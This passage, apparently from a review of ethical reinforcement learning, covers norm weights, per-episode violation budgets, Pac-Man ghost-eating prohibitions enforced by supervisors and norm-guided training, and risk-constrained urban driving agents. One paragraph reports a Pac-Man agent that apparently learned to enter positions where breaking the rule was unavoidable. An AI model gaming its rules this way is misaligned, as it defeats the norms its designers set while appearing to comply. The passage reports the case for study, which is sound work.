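With written rules alone, the car accelerated abruptly to avoid waiting. With learned norms alone, it accelerated more like a person but then drove across without giving way. HAVA with α = 0.1 stayed within the social norm most of the time and missed it by 0.8 km/h on average. Its driving did not differ significantly from that of the simulated people (p = 0.42).

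That result shows less about human norms than it seems to, because the simulated people follow the same driving model that supplies HAVA's safety rules, with different top speeds and accelerations. The two sources of norms therefore seldom disagree, except when the people break the speed limit. The car that used only learned norms had no safety rules and drove with crash detection switched off. Its dangerous crossing shows that a reduced reward may not prevent a violation, even with the α that worked for HAVA. HAVA's safe crossing depended heavily on the rules that override the car's choices. Varys and colleagues add that HAVA can't tell antisocial behaviour from social behaviour if both are legal and appear in the data.

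### Can an agent buy a violation?

An agent will still break a norm if the extra task reward outweighs the weighted penalty. With a weight of 3.1, policy B beats policy A by 15 to 14.9. If A's task return rises from 18 to 19, perhaps because somebody offers a bonus for fast deliveries, A wins again. The theorem still holds, but this is a new environment with a new minimum weight, and perhaps nobody has recalculated it. Setting the weight at 1,000 increases the task reward needed to outweigh the penalty, but a large enough reward still would.

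A strict priority ordering does remove it. Under a lexicographic ordering, the designer compares policies by their ethical returns and uses task returns only to break ties, much as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. B then ranks above A however large A's task return is. Researchers have built such orderings into trained agents, including a simulated taxi. Within one fixed environment, the minimum weight of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gives the same result as a strict ordering, with the advantage that any standard learning algorithm can use it.

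Strict priority works badly when every useful action carries some risk. Suppose a delivery car has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting somebody on each trip, and none if it stays in the garage. A lexicographic agent never leaves the garage, because no number of deliveries can make up for that risk. A designer who finds this absurd has to tolerate some risk, either by letting enough benefit outweigh it or by ignoring violations below a threshold.

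Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested such a threshold in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights creatures. They also object to weights because a weighted sum of average returns treats an agent that commits one violation in every episode the same as an agent that commits ten in one episode and none in the next nine. Good conduct in those nine episodes can't undo violations such as killing harmless animals.

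Their alternative applies the threshold within each episode. If the budget is one violation, an agent that commits one keeps nearly all of its task return for that episode, but a second violation multiplies that return by about 0.0025. The agent can't make up for this in other episodes. It also needs the number of violations so far, so its state includes a running total.

Singh and colleagues compared this method with a range of fixed weights and with a Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty during training whenever the average number of violations exceeds the budget. The methods were indistinguishable in average task return and average violations. Singh and colleagues then compared the worst tenth of episodes among agents with similar task returns. In those episodes, agents trained with fixed weights averaged 2.20 violations, the Lagrangian agents 1.14, and the agents with a per-episode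 budget 1.04.

The large gap between fixed weights and the other two methods doesn't contradict the theorem. If a policy never breaks a norm, there are no bad episodes for an average to obscure. The objection applies when the designer allows some violations or the agent fails to learn the best policy. In a game as large as Craftax, nobody can calculate the minimum weight in advance.

A budget can also let the agent gain from harmful acts below the limit. In the version of the game that forbids killing harmless creatures, Singh and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for a killing within the budget, while the agent gains about 2.5 from it. They deliberately set the penalty below the gain so that the agent would use its allowance and they could see whether it stopped at the limit.

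## Pac-Man forbidden to eat ghosts: learned and written rules

Like Craftax, the arcade game Pac-Man can reward an agent for breaking a rule, but its world is simpler. Since 2018, researchers have used it to test several ways of imposing one rule, that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. They kept the maze and the points nearly the same, so their results are easier to compare than most in this field.

### What a ghost is worth

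Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 squares that contains 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. Eating a pellet adds 10 points to the score, each step subtracts 1, and clearing the maze adds 500. Colliding with a ghost ends the game and subtracts 500. The maze has two power pellets. When Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each.

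Each ghost can come back and become scared again, so Pac-Man can eat ghosts up to four times per game, for 800 points. The score can't exceed 2,170 with ghosts or 1,370 without them, so the rule against eating them removes more than a third of the maximum. The ghosts reappear unharmed, and nobody claims that the rule has much moral content. It is useful because it is easy to state and obeying it means giving up many points.

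### Learning the prohibition from examples

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, assumed that the agent has no written rule and sees only examples of good conduct. They trained one policy to maximise the game score and another to maximise a reward function inferred from 100 demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning.

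The inferred reward has four terms. Rescaled to the size of the game's own rewards, they are about 3 for eating a pellet, 53 for winning, −225 for losing and −930 for eating a ghost. The method therefore recovered the rule against eating ghosts, and penalized eating one about four times as heavily as losing the game.

The demonstrations came from a trained Pac-Man agent rather than from people. The researchers had trained it with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, and had it make a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. As in Wu and Lin's experiments, the method recovered a rule that its designers had put into the data. Noothigattu and colleagues say they would have preferred human demonstrations.

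Over 100 games, the constrained policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, while the score-maximising policy averaged 1,676 points. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, argues against using the constrained policy all the time because people who demonstrate a constraint well may not play the game well or cover every part of it.

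Noothigattu and colleagues therefore added an "orchestrator", which chooses between the two policies at every step. It is a contextual bandit, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses one of several arms and sees only what that arm pays. In the contextual version, the player first receives a description of the situation and learns which arm pays best in which situation. Here the arms are the two policies, and the chosen policy makes Pac-Man's next move. The orchestrator then receives

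λ(r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R)

where r_C is the inferred reward for the move, r_R is its reward in the game, and V_C and V_R are the two policies' estimates of the value of the next state. Without these estimates, the orchestrator would ignore everything that happens after the next move. The designer sets λ between 0, which considers only the game, and 1, which considers only the constraint.

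Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. A rough calculation explains this abrupt change. If we ignore the value of later states, eating a ghost adds 200 × (1 − λ) − 930λ, which is positive if λ is below about 0.18 and negative if it is above. The orchestrator therefore sets a penalty for breaking the rule, like the weight in the public civility game, and a large enough reward for eating ghosts would outweigh that penalty.

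The orchestrator's advantage is that an observer can see which policy is in control. For moderate values of λ above the threshold, it used the score-maximising policy until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, switched to the constrained policy while any ghost was scared, and switched back afterwards. The designers helped produce this sensible pattern by giving the orchestrator only one feature of the game, the distance to the nearest scared ghost. Before Pac-Man eats a power pellet, that feature is the same whether the pellet is in an empty corner or has two ghosts beside it, so the orchestrator can't switch early to avoid trouble.

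### A supervisor that checks every move

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues wrote the rule down instead. They added a separate program, the normative supervisor, to a Pac-Man agent that had already learned to maximise its score. The supervisor removes any move that would break a norm, and Pac-Man makes the remaining move with the highest Q-value. The supervisor doesn't change the Q-values.

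The supervisor reasons in a deontic logic, a logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, then p is forbidden when O(not p) holds and permitted when it doesn't. The logic is also defeasible, which means that further information can override a default conclusion, so rules can have exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. To treat the permission as an exception to the prohibition, a program also needs the definition that turning right counts as proceeding. Such definitions, called constitutive norms, connect a general rule to particular actions.

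Suppose Pac-Man is at a crossroads and a scared ghost is on the next square to the north. The supervisor first records both positions, the ghost's scared state and the available moves. It can't predict where the ghost will go, so it treats every square within one step of the ghost as a place where Pac-Man might eat it. That includes the square to the north and the one Pac-Man is on. A constitutive norm then makes going north count as eating the ghost, and another does the same for standing still. Since eating ghosts is forbidden, the supervisor infers that both moves are forbidden too, which leaves east, south and west. If the Q-values are 180 for north, 40 for east, 25 for south and 10 for west, Pac-Man goes east, although it would have gone north without the supervisor.

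Over 100 games, the agent without the supervisor won 87%, averaged 1,504 points and ate 1.70 ghosts per game. With the supervisor, it won 92%, averaged 1,212 points and ate no ghosts. In a test of 1,000 games, however, the supervised agent ate 43 ghosts.

Neufeld and colleagues also tested an agent whose training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. Without a supervisor, it ate only 0.05 ghosts per game because it had learned to keep away from every ghost. It does the right thing for an irrelevant reason, as does the car that has only learned to avoid a square.

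A "vegetarian" version protects only the blue ghost. The designers created it by deleting the rule about the orange ghost, without retraining the agent. In 100 games, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost and 79 orange ones, won 94% of the time and averaged 1,414 points. The supervisor can therefore enforce a selective rule and apply a rule change immediately.

### When every move breaks the rule

Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. Going either way counts as eating a ghost, and so does standing still, because a ghost may move onto Pac-Man's square. Since no move complies with every norm, the supervisor picks the least bad one. It scores each move by the number of norms the move would comply with minus the number it would violate, and keeps the move with the highest score. If several moves tie, the agent chooses among them using its Q-values. This method is quick, but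 it gives every norm the same weight, so one grave violation can score higher than two trivial ones.

Some norms, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after a violation. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a standard example about a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. Cottages by the sea are an exception, so a fence there breaks no rule. Elsewhere, a white fence still breaks the rule against fences, but it is better than a fence of another colour.

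The supervisor's designers tried a rule of this kind, under which Pac-Man must be standing still if it eats a ghost. They applied it to a position, taken from an earlier game, where every move broke the original rule. The supervisor now recommended only standing still, and the position continued to count as a violation.

Once Pac-Man is trapped, every move the supervisor can choose violates a norm. Pac-Man's fate was decided earlier, when it ate the power pellet or entered the corridor. The supervisor allowed both moves because neither broke a norm. It checks whether the next move is compliant, but not whether that move leads to a position with no compliant moves.

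A program could prevent this by working backwards from the trapped positions. It would mark them as unsafe, then mark every position from which the ghosts could force Pac-Man into an unsafe one, and repeat until there were no more to mark. Shielding can do this before the agent starts acting, but it needs a model of how the environment behaves, while Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor needs only a description of the current state. Even with perfect foresight, Pac-Man may be unable to both survive and obey the rules in some positions.

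The supervisor misses another kind of violation entirely. If Pac-Man and a dangerous ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment, the game makes the ghost scared just before determining which one gets eaten, so Pac-Man eats the ghost. The ghost wasn't scared when Pac-Man chose the move, so no norm prohibited the move.

The supervisor saves a report of each position in which it finds no compliant move. Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to identify four dangerous points in the maze and added a rule that keeps Pac-Man away from them when a ghost is near. In the vegetarian game, the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from one in 100 games to none, which is too small a difference to show that the rule worked. When the team later ran 1,000 games with an agent that had trained for longer, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts with or without the rule.

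A broader rule can do more harm than good. The designers also tried forbidding Pac-Man to enter the squares with power pellets, which made eating ghosts impossible. Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 1,000 games but won only 13.9% of them. Its Q-values still favoured the blocked squares. When the supervisor removed the best move, the next best was sometimes to stand still, so Pac-Man could stay beside a pellet it wasn't allowed to eat until a ghost caught it.

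Permissions can also affect what the agent learns. Another version allowed Pac-Man to eat ghosts freely once it had eaten one. It broke the original rule in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts in total. The designers suggest that the extra rewards taught the agent to get into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. If so, this is a mild case of gaming a norm, made possible because Pac-Man kept the points from its violations.

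### A duty of benevolence and a penalty for each violation

In Neufeld's 2022 method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, the agent receives a fixed penalty during training each time it makes a move that the supervisor can prove is forbidden. The agent keeps separate Q-values for these penalties. The penalties also affect the values of earlier moves, so entering a dangerous corridor can get a low value even though it breaks no norm.

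Neufeld compares this to a car whose shortest route crosses private land it may not enter. A supervisor that checks one move at a time stops the car at the boundary, and it has to turn round. A car that has learned from the penalty can choose a different road at the start.

The prohibition in these experiments follows from Pac-Man's more general duty to be benevolent. The rules don't fully define benevolence, but they state that eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Further definitions specify which moves count as eating a ghost. From these rules, the supervisor derives the same prohibition as in the vegan game. To protect the orange ghost too, a designer only has to add that eating it counts as eating a person. The rules don't require Pac-Man to help anybody, so its benevolence amounts to a duty not to harm.

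The agent can combine its two sets of Q-values by adding them, with a weight on the penalties, as in the public civility game, or by ranking them lexicographically, with the penalties first.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical. Changing it from −1 to −10 multiplies every policy's expected penalty by ten, so the same policies still have the smallest expected penalty. The penalty's size therefore doesn't matter for the ranking method. The weighted sum still needs a large enough weight, though a larger penalty lowers the minimum weight required.

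Neufeld first tested the method in a maze of 5 by 3 squares with one ghost and one power pellet. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. The weighted and ranked versions gave identical results.

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Game score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
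| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

In this maze, adding the supervisor to an ordinary agent stopped all the violations but ruined its play. Norm-guided training alone preserved the agent's play, but the agent still ate the ghost in about one game in seven. Combining the two did best on nearly every measure. The combined agent's only violation in 1,000 games was a collision at the power pellet, and it scored slightly higher than the agent with no rule. The agent with no rule was free to play the same way, so it hadn't found the best policy, unless the small difference is due to chance.

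Neufeld then moved to the full maze, which has far too many states for a table of Q-values, so the agent estimates each Q-value as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. The ranking method failed here because its Pac-Man stayed on its starting square, where it couldn't break the rule. The weighted version still worked, winning 91.9% of 1,000 games and eating 34 ghosts. An agent with no rule ate 1,669.

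The features also determined what the agent could learn. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the norm-guided agent still avoided both ghosts because its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. The delivery car's state had the same flaw when it left out the cat. An ordinary agent with a supervisor ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. After Neufeld gave the norm-guided agent separate features for the two colours, it ate 813 blue ghosts but also 20 orange ones.

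### The rules rewritten for another program

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter kept the trained agent but replaced the supervisor's logic with answer set programming, in which a designer describes a problem as a set of rules and a general-purpose program called a solver finds the combinations of conclusions that satisfy them. The designer can mark some rules as weak constraints, which the solver may break for a penalty. Each weak constraint has a priority level, and the solver minimises the penalty at the highest level first, then at the next. This suits norms, which people can break and which differ in importance.

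In 1,000 vegan games, this version ate 31 ghosts, compared with 43 for the original supervisor, and took about a third less time per game. Hatschka and colleagues conclude that their version does better on both measures. The difference in speed is clear, but with counts this small, the difference in ghosts eaten could be due to chance.

The vegetarian comparison is weaker still. With the new version, Pac-Man ate about one blue ghost in 1,000 games, won 90.6% of them and averaged 1,366 points. Hatschka and colleagues compare this with 0.01 blue ghosts per game for the original supervisor, but that rate comes from the test of 100 games, in which Pac-Man ate a single blue ghost. In the original supervisor's 1,000 vegetarian games, Pac-Man ate none.

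The new "weak vegan" rules show more clearly what the method adds. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, may eat the orange one only if it has already eaten a ghost, and must stand still for one move after eating either. Protecting the blue ghost has the highest priority. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about two blue ghosts and 43 orange ones, compared with 13 blue and 18 orange under the vegan rules. The priority appears to have worked as intended, because a Pac-Man trapped between the two ghosts now has a reason to eat the orange one. The exception probably accounts for some of the difference, since it also lets Pac-Man eat more orange ghosts after the first ghost it eats.

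Hatschka and colleagues note that even a simple duty can require many constraints, because someone has to work out which moves would fulfil it. In their example, an agent with a duty to keep a child dry must avoid pouring water on the child, and may also have to stop the child from going outside when it is about to rain. A list of forbidden moves therefore captures the duty poorly.

### What each method needs and what it can explain

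The results in the full maze are close together.

| Method | Test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000 | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Constrained policy learned from demonstrations | 100 | Not reported | 1,269 | 0.03 |
| Supervisor | 1,000 | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.043 |
| Supervisor using answer set programming | 1,000 | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.031 |
| Norm-guided training | 1,000 | 91.9% | 1,228 | 0.034 |
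| Norm-guided training with supervisor | 1,000 | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0.021 |

Every method prevented at least 97% of the ghost-eating, and win rates hardly changed where they were reported. Most of the differences between the methods could be due to chance. Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts with the supervisor alone and 21 when it was combined with norm-guided training, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. It fits the theory that training helps Pac-Man avoid traps, while the supervisor catches violations that are still avoidable.

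The choice between the methods therefore depends mostly on what a designer can provide. Noothigattu and colleagues' method needs demonstrations, features in which the constraint is visible, and a value for λ. It is the only one that doesn't need a stated rule, which would matter if people could recognise good conduct but not define it. Pac-Man can't test that advantage, because the rule fits in one sentence and the researchers used it to generate the demonstrations. The supervisor needs a written rule, definitions that connect it to individual moves, and an accurate description of the current state. Norm-guided training needs all of this plus suitable features and, in the weighted version, a weight. If the rule changes, the agent has to train again.

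The methods also differ in what they can explain. The orchestrator shows which policy chose a move, but not why. The supervisor can show which norm ruled out which move and which definitions connected them. It can't explain why Pac-Man chose one permitted move over another, since that depends on the Q-values. A norm-guided agent also stores what it learns about the rule in its Q-values, so a designer who wants explanations has to keep the supervisor running during play.

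Neufeld's later work continues to combine written norms with penalties during training. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts a technique from safe reinforcement learning called the restraining bolt. A designer describes each kind of violation in a temporal logic, and the agent receives a penalty when a violation occurs. The logic can express norms about what has already happened or must happen later in an episode, as well as exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations. But the designer had to set the size of the penalties by trial and error and, according to Robohub's account of the follow-up work, had to retrain the agent whenever the norms changed.

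The follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), treats each norm as a separate objective. An algorithm chooses the weights, and designers can rank and update the norms. The paper also provides formal guarantees that the agent will minimise violations. These address the supervisor's main weakness by covering the whole course of behaviour instead of one move at a time. They don't rule out violations entirely, because ghosts move at random and can sometimes block every escape route.

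## Urban driving among pedestrians and cyclists

Pac-Man's designers could forbid unsafe moves because most positions also offered a safe one. On a city street, a pedestrian may step off the kerb at any moment, so a car that had to avoid every risk could not drive at all. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, Li and Okhrin (2025) therefore train a simulated car to keep its total risk below a limit. They first posted the work in August 2025 as *Learning to Drive Ethically*, where they call the agent EthicAR, and retitled it in a November revision.

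The August version uses the MetaDrive simulator to recreate traffic scenes that Waymo, a developer of driverless cars, recorded in six American cities. The car observes its own speed and position, the next two points on its route, the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists. Li and Okhrin assume that its sensors measure all of this accurately. The agent chooses a target speed, a sideways position and how long to take to reach them, up to two seconds. Ordinary control software then plans a smooth path and follows it. This car can slow down, unlike the one in the toy driving tasks.

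The car receives a task reward for making progress and keeping to a desired speed, and 25 for arriving. It loses 15 for leaving the road, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. At the desired speed it receives about 0.7 every tenth of a second, so the penalty for hitting a pedestrian equals about two seconds of reward for good driving, although a collision also ends the trip and all further reward. If the car can only leave the road or hit another vehicle, the penalty for hitting the vehicle is smaller. There is no penalty for a near miss. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) criticises driving rewards of this kind because a penalty for collisions alone does not account for the risk in the actions that lead up to them.

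### A limit on expected cost

Li and Okhrin use a cost, separate from the reward, to measure the danger to people. The agent must maximise its expected total reward, J, while keeping its expected total cost, D, at or below a limit, η. This setup is called a constrained Markov decision process.

Standard learning algorithms maximise a single number, so the agent works with

J − λ(D − η)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. The price changes during training. After each batch of experience, the algorithm computes

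λ ← λ + step size × (D − η)

and sets λ to zero if the result is negative. The price therefore rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the limit on average cost is 0.6, λ is 2 and the step size is 0.5. When the car comes up behind a cyclist, overtaking adds 3 to its reward and 1.4 to its cost. Overtaking is therefore worth 3 − 2 × 1.4 = 0.2, so the car overtakes. Its average cost over all trips is 1.0, which is 0.4 too high, so the update raises λ to 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2. Overtaking is now worth 3 − 2.2 × 1.4 = −0.08, so the car learns to wait. If the average cost then drops to 0.4, the next update lowers λ to 2.1, which makes overtaking slightly better than waiting again. λ hovers around 2.14, where the two choices are equally good. In practice, designers use much smaller steps to prevent large swings.

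The multiplier λ serves the same purpose as the weight in the public civility game, but training finds its value, so nobody needs to know every state and probability beforehand. If the reward for overtaking doubled, λ would rise to about 4.3 and the car would end up at the same limit.

The designer still has to choose the limit. Li and Okhrin tried 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0, none of which translates directly into injuries per kilometre. Singh and colleagues' objection also applies here. The limit is on an average over trips, so many uneventful trips can offset a very dangerous one.

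### From a planned path to a risk

The cost starts from the path the car has planned. For each nearby vehicle, a neural network predicts a future path and how uncertain it is. The program then checks, moment by moment, whether the outlines of the two vehicles would overlap. If they wouldn't, the collision probability is zero. If they would, it is

P = e^(−d²/2)

where d is the distance between the car and the other vehicle's predicted position, measured in units of the prediction's uncertainty. At d = 1 the probability is 0.61, and at d = 2 it is 0.14.

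Li and Okhrin use the overlap check to save computing time, but it also assigns a collision probability of zero to a path that clears a cyclist by ten centimetres. That is a strange result for a measure of everyday risk, since passing too closely is one of the most common ways to endanger a cyclist.

The program takes the future paths of pedestrians and cyclists from the recording rather than predicting them, and adds some random error. Only the cost calculation uses these paths, so the finished car doesn't need them. But the use of recorded paths suggests that the simulated pedestrians follow their recordings whatever the car does. If so, the car can't learn how people react when it approaches.

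The risk to a person is the collision probability multiplied by the harm, a number between 0 and 1. The harm depends mainly on how violently the collision changes that person's speed:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(4.457 − 0.177Δv − c))

Here c is 0.244 for a collision from the side and −0.431 for one from the rear. Δv is the speed at which the two parties meet, multiplied by the other party's share of their combined mass, so the lighter party has the larger Δv. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 90-kilogram cyclist from the side at 10 metres per second, Δv is 9.4 metres per second for the cyclist and 0.6 for the people in the car. The harm score is 0.073 for the cyclist and 0.016 for the people in the car.

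Li and Okhrin say that they treat all road users equally. Under their formula, if two cars of the same weight collide at the same speed, the people in each get a harm score of 0.035. The cyclist's score is about twice that, purely because of the difference in mass. The August version lists one set of coefficients for everybody, so the formula doesn't account for the seat belt and steel body that protect a motorist but not a cyclist. The task reward does rank road users, with penalties of 15 and 10.

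Li and Okhrin note that a designer could further protect pedestrians and cyclists by giving more weight to the risks they face. *Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding* proposes a scheme that weights risks by the category of road user.

### Average, equality and worst case

Li and Okhrin combine several people's risks into one cost by adapting three principles from earlier work on ethical path planning. The "Bayes" term is the average risk over everyone involved, including the people in the agent's car. The equality term is the average difference in risk between pairs of these people. The maximin term is the largest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.

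These can lead to different choices. Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the agent while a car approaches in the other lane. The agent can brake, and probably still hit the cyclist at low speed. It can squeeze past the cyclist at speed, or it can swerve into the oncoming lane and risk a head-on collision. The probabilities below are invented, and the harm scores are within the range the formula gives at urban speeds. The example leaves out the small risk to the agent's passengers from hitting the cyclist.

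| Manoeuvre | Collision probability | Harm | Risk to agent | Risk to car | Risk to cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Squeeze past | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Swerve | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |

From these risks, the three terms are as follows, with a power of 1 for the worst case.

| Manoeuvre | Average | Inequality | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
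| Brake | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.03 |
| Squeeze past | 0.0033 | 0.0067 | 0.10 |
| Swerve | 0.0053 | 0.0053 | 0.20 |

Squeezing past scores best on the average, swerving on equality and braking on the worst case. Many people would find it odd that swerving scores best on equality because it spreads danger over two carloads of people. A manoeuvre that exposed all three parties to a risk of 0.015 would score even better, with no inequality at all. A measure of equality improves when the safest person becomes less safe, so it makes sense only alongside a measure of total risk.

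Li and Okhrin weight the three terms equally, at 3.33. The total cost is then 0.15 for braking, 0.37 for squeezing past and 0.70 for swerving, so the car brakes. But the worst-case term is much larger than the other two because it leaves out the probability. It accounts for two thirds of the cost of braking and over 90% of the cost of each alternative. In situations like this one, the car therefore mostly minimises the worst possible injury, and the other two principles have little effect.

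Li and Okhrin also define a "selfish" cost, which is ten times the average risk to the agent's own car. In the example, this cost is zero for both braking and squeezing past, so it gives the agent no reason to slow down for the cyclist.

### Replaying the rare dangerous moments

In training, the cost was almost always close to zero, with an occasional spike. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives this as the main reason why constrained methods often fail to eliminate violations. As the agent's driving improves, it has fewer examples of danger to learn from.

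EthicAR's learning algorithm stores past moments in a memory called the replay buffer and repeatedly samples them to correct its estimates. If it sampled at random, it would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Li and Okhrin therefore use prioritised experience replay, which samples a moment more often if the agent's estimate for it was far off. This error is the bracketed term in the SARSA formula, the difference between the old estimate and the new evidence.

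EthicAR has one such error for the reward and another for the cost, and it gives more weight to the larger one. A near collision with a reward error of 0.5 and a cost error of 2 gets weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so its priority is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.7. Li and Okhrin cap the ratio between the two errors at 5, so an ordinary moment with a reward error of 0.5 and a cost error of 0.01 gets a priority of about 0.42. In the simplest version, the chance of drawing a moment is proportional to its priority, so the near collision is drawn about four times as often as the ordinary moment. If near collisions like this make up 0.5% of all moments, they make up about 2% of the samples.

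Replaying dangerous moments more often would, by itself, make the agent overestimate how dangerous the streets are. The algorithm compensates by making a smaller correction each time it replays a moment that it draws unusually often. It also gives danger no priority of its own, so it stops favouring a near collision once the agent can predict its cost accurately, even if the agent still drives into such situations.

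### Results on unseen scenes

Li and Okhrin trained their agents on 1,300 recorded scenes and tested them on 75 others from the same dataset. The "standard" agent had the task reward and no risk cost. Another agent subtracted the cost from the reward as an ordinary penalty, with no limit. Two more were versions of EthicAR, one without prioritised replay and one without the neural network's memory of the last few moments. The table shows the average risk to other road users in the test.

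| Agent | Whose risk counts | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nobody's | 0.398 | no limit | no limit |
| Penalty in the reward | Own | 0.164 | no limit | no limit |
| Penalty in the reward | Everyone's | 0.158 | no limit | no limit |
| EthicAR without memory | Own | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| EthicAR without memory | Everyone's | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| EthicAR without prioritised replay | Own | 0.154 | 0.128 | 0.176 |
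| EthicAR without prioritised replay | Everyone's | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| EthicAR | Own | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| EthicAR | Everyone's | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

With the strictest limit, the ethical version of EthicAR imposed 82% less risk on others than the standard agent. Much of that reduction is possible without accounting for risk to others. The agent with a simple penalty for its own risk imposed 59% less, since avoiding a collision also protects the other party.

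A fairer comparison is between the ethical and selfish versions of EthicAR. The ethical version imposed 28% less risk at the strictest limit and also imposed less at the other two. But the same limit is stricter for the ethical car, because the ethical cost counts the worst possible harm in full. Braking for the cyclist in the example uses up 0.15 of the ethical car's allowance and none of the selfish car's. Part of the ethical car's advantage may therefore come from its stricter limit. Li and Okhrin could have checked this by tightening the selfish car's limit until both cars drove equally fast.

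The ethical cost helped little in the two versions with a missing part, where agents that counted everyone's risk imposed more risk on others than selfish agents did in five of six comparisons. Li and Okhrin attribute this to the agents never learning to stay within the limit, and the training curves support that explanation. With a limit of 1.0, all the agents earned similar rewards, but only the full EthicAR got its cost below the limit. However, the variation around each average is about as large as the average (0.071 ± 0.074 for the best agent), and the August version reports no significance test.

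Li and Okhrin put more emphasis on the risk to the car itself. At the two stricter limits, the ethical EthicAR was safer for its own passengers than the selfish one, with risks of 0.029 and 0.031 compared with 0.041 and 0.044. They conclude that consideration for others also protects the car. At the loosest limit, however, the selfish car was safer, with a risk of 0.025 compared with 0.031.

All these figures use the same risk formula that the agents learned from. Time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would meet if neither changed course, is a more independent check. Li and Okhrin counted the moments when it was below two seconds and the risk to others was above 0.25. The ethical EthicAR had three such moments, far fewer than the standard agent.

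Li and Okhrin also describe four scenes in detail. In one, a cyclist is ahead of the car on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic. EthicAR stays behind, while the other agents try to overtake. In another, the car has right of way, but a vehicle turns into its road. The standard agent and the one without prioritised replay maintain their speed and crash into it. EthicAR moves over slightly to give a cyclist more room, then lets the vehicle in. Because Li and Okhrin chose the scenes themselves, these examples of what the trained car can do don't establish how often it does so.

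The August version doesn't report how many test trips each agent completed or how long they took, which matters because a car can lower its risk by going slowly. The November revision does more to address this, reporting 25–45% fewer conflicts than agents with comparable task success, across two benchmarks and five training runs, with comfort measures within 5%.

None of the comparisons removes one of the three ethical terms. An agent trained on the worst-case term alone might drive just as well, which would make the average and equality terms unnecessary.

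### Learning the reward from two people

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to learn an ethical cost from people's choices instead of writing it themselves, as EthicAR's designers did. Their system is meant to take over from a car's normal driving software only when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It then chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right.

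They wrote 200 such situations, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each possible path. The paper includes images from the driving simulator CARLA as illustrations, but it doesn't run any driving simulations. A written codebook gives the correct answer for each situation under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer is the move that hits the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer is always to stay on course, on the grounds that the car must never use a person as a means to save others.

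Two students with no training in ethics then compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. From these choices, Mbrice and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that gives each move a score. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer move A to move B is

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point higher than the alternative, people should prefer A 73% of the time. The agent's reward combined this learned score (70%) with a fixed safety reward (30%).

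The Kantian agent learned to stay on course every time. Mbrice and colleagues treat this only as a check that the software works, because a program that ignored the situation would have done the same.

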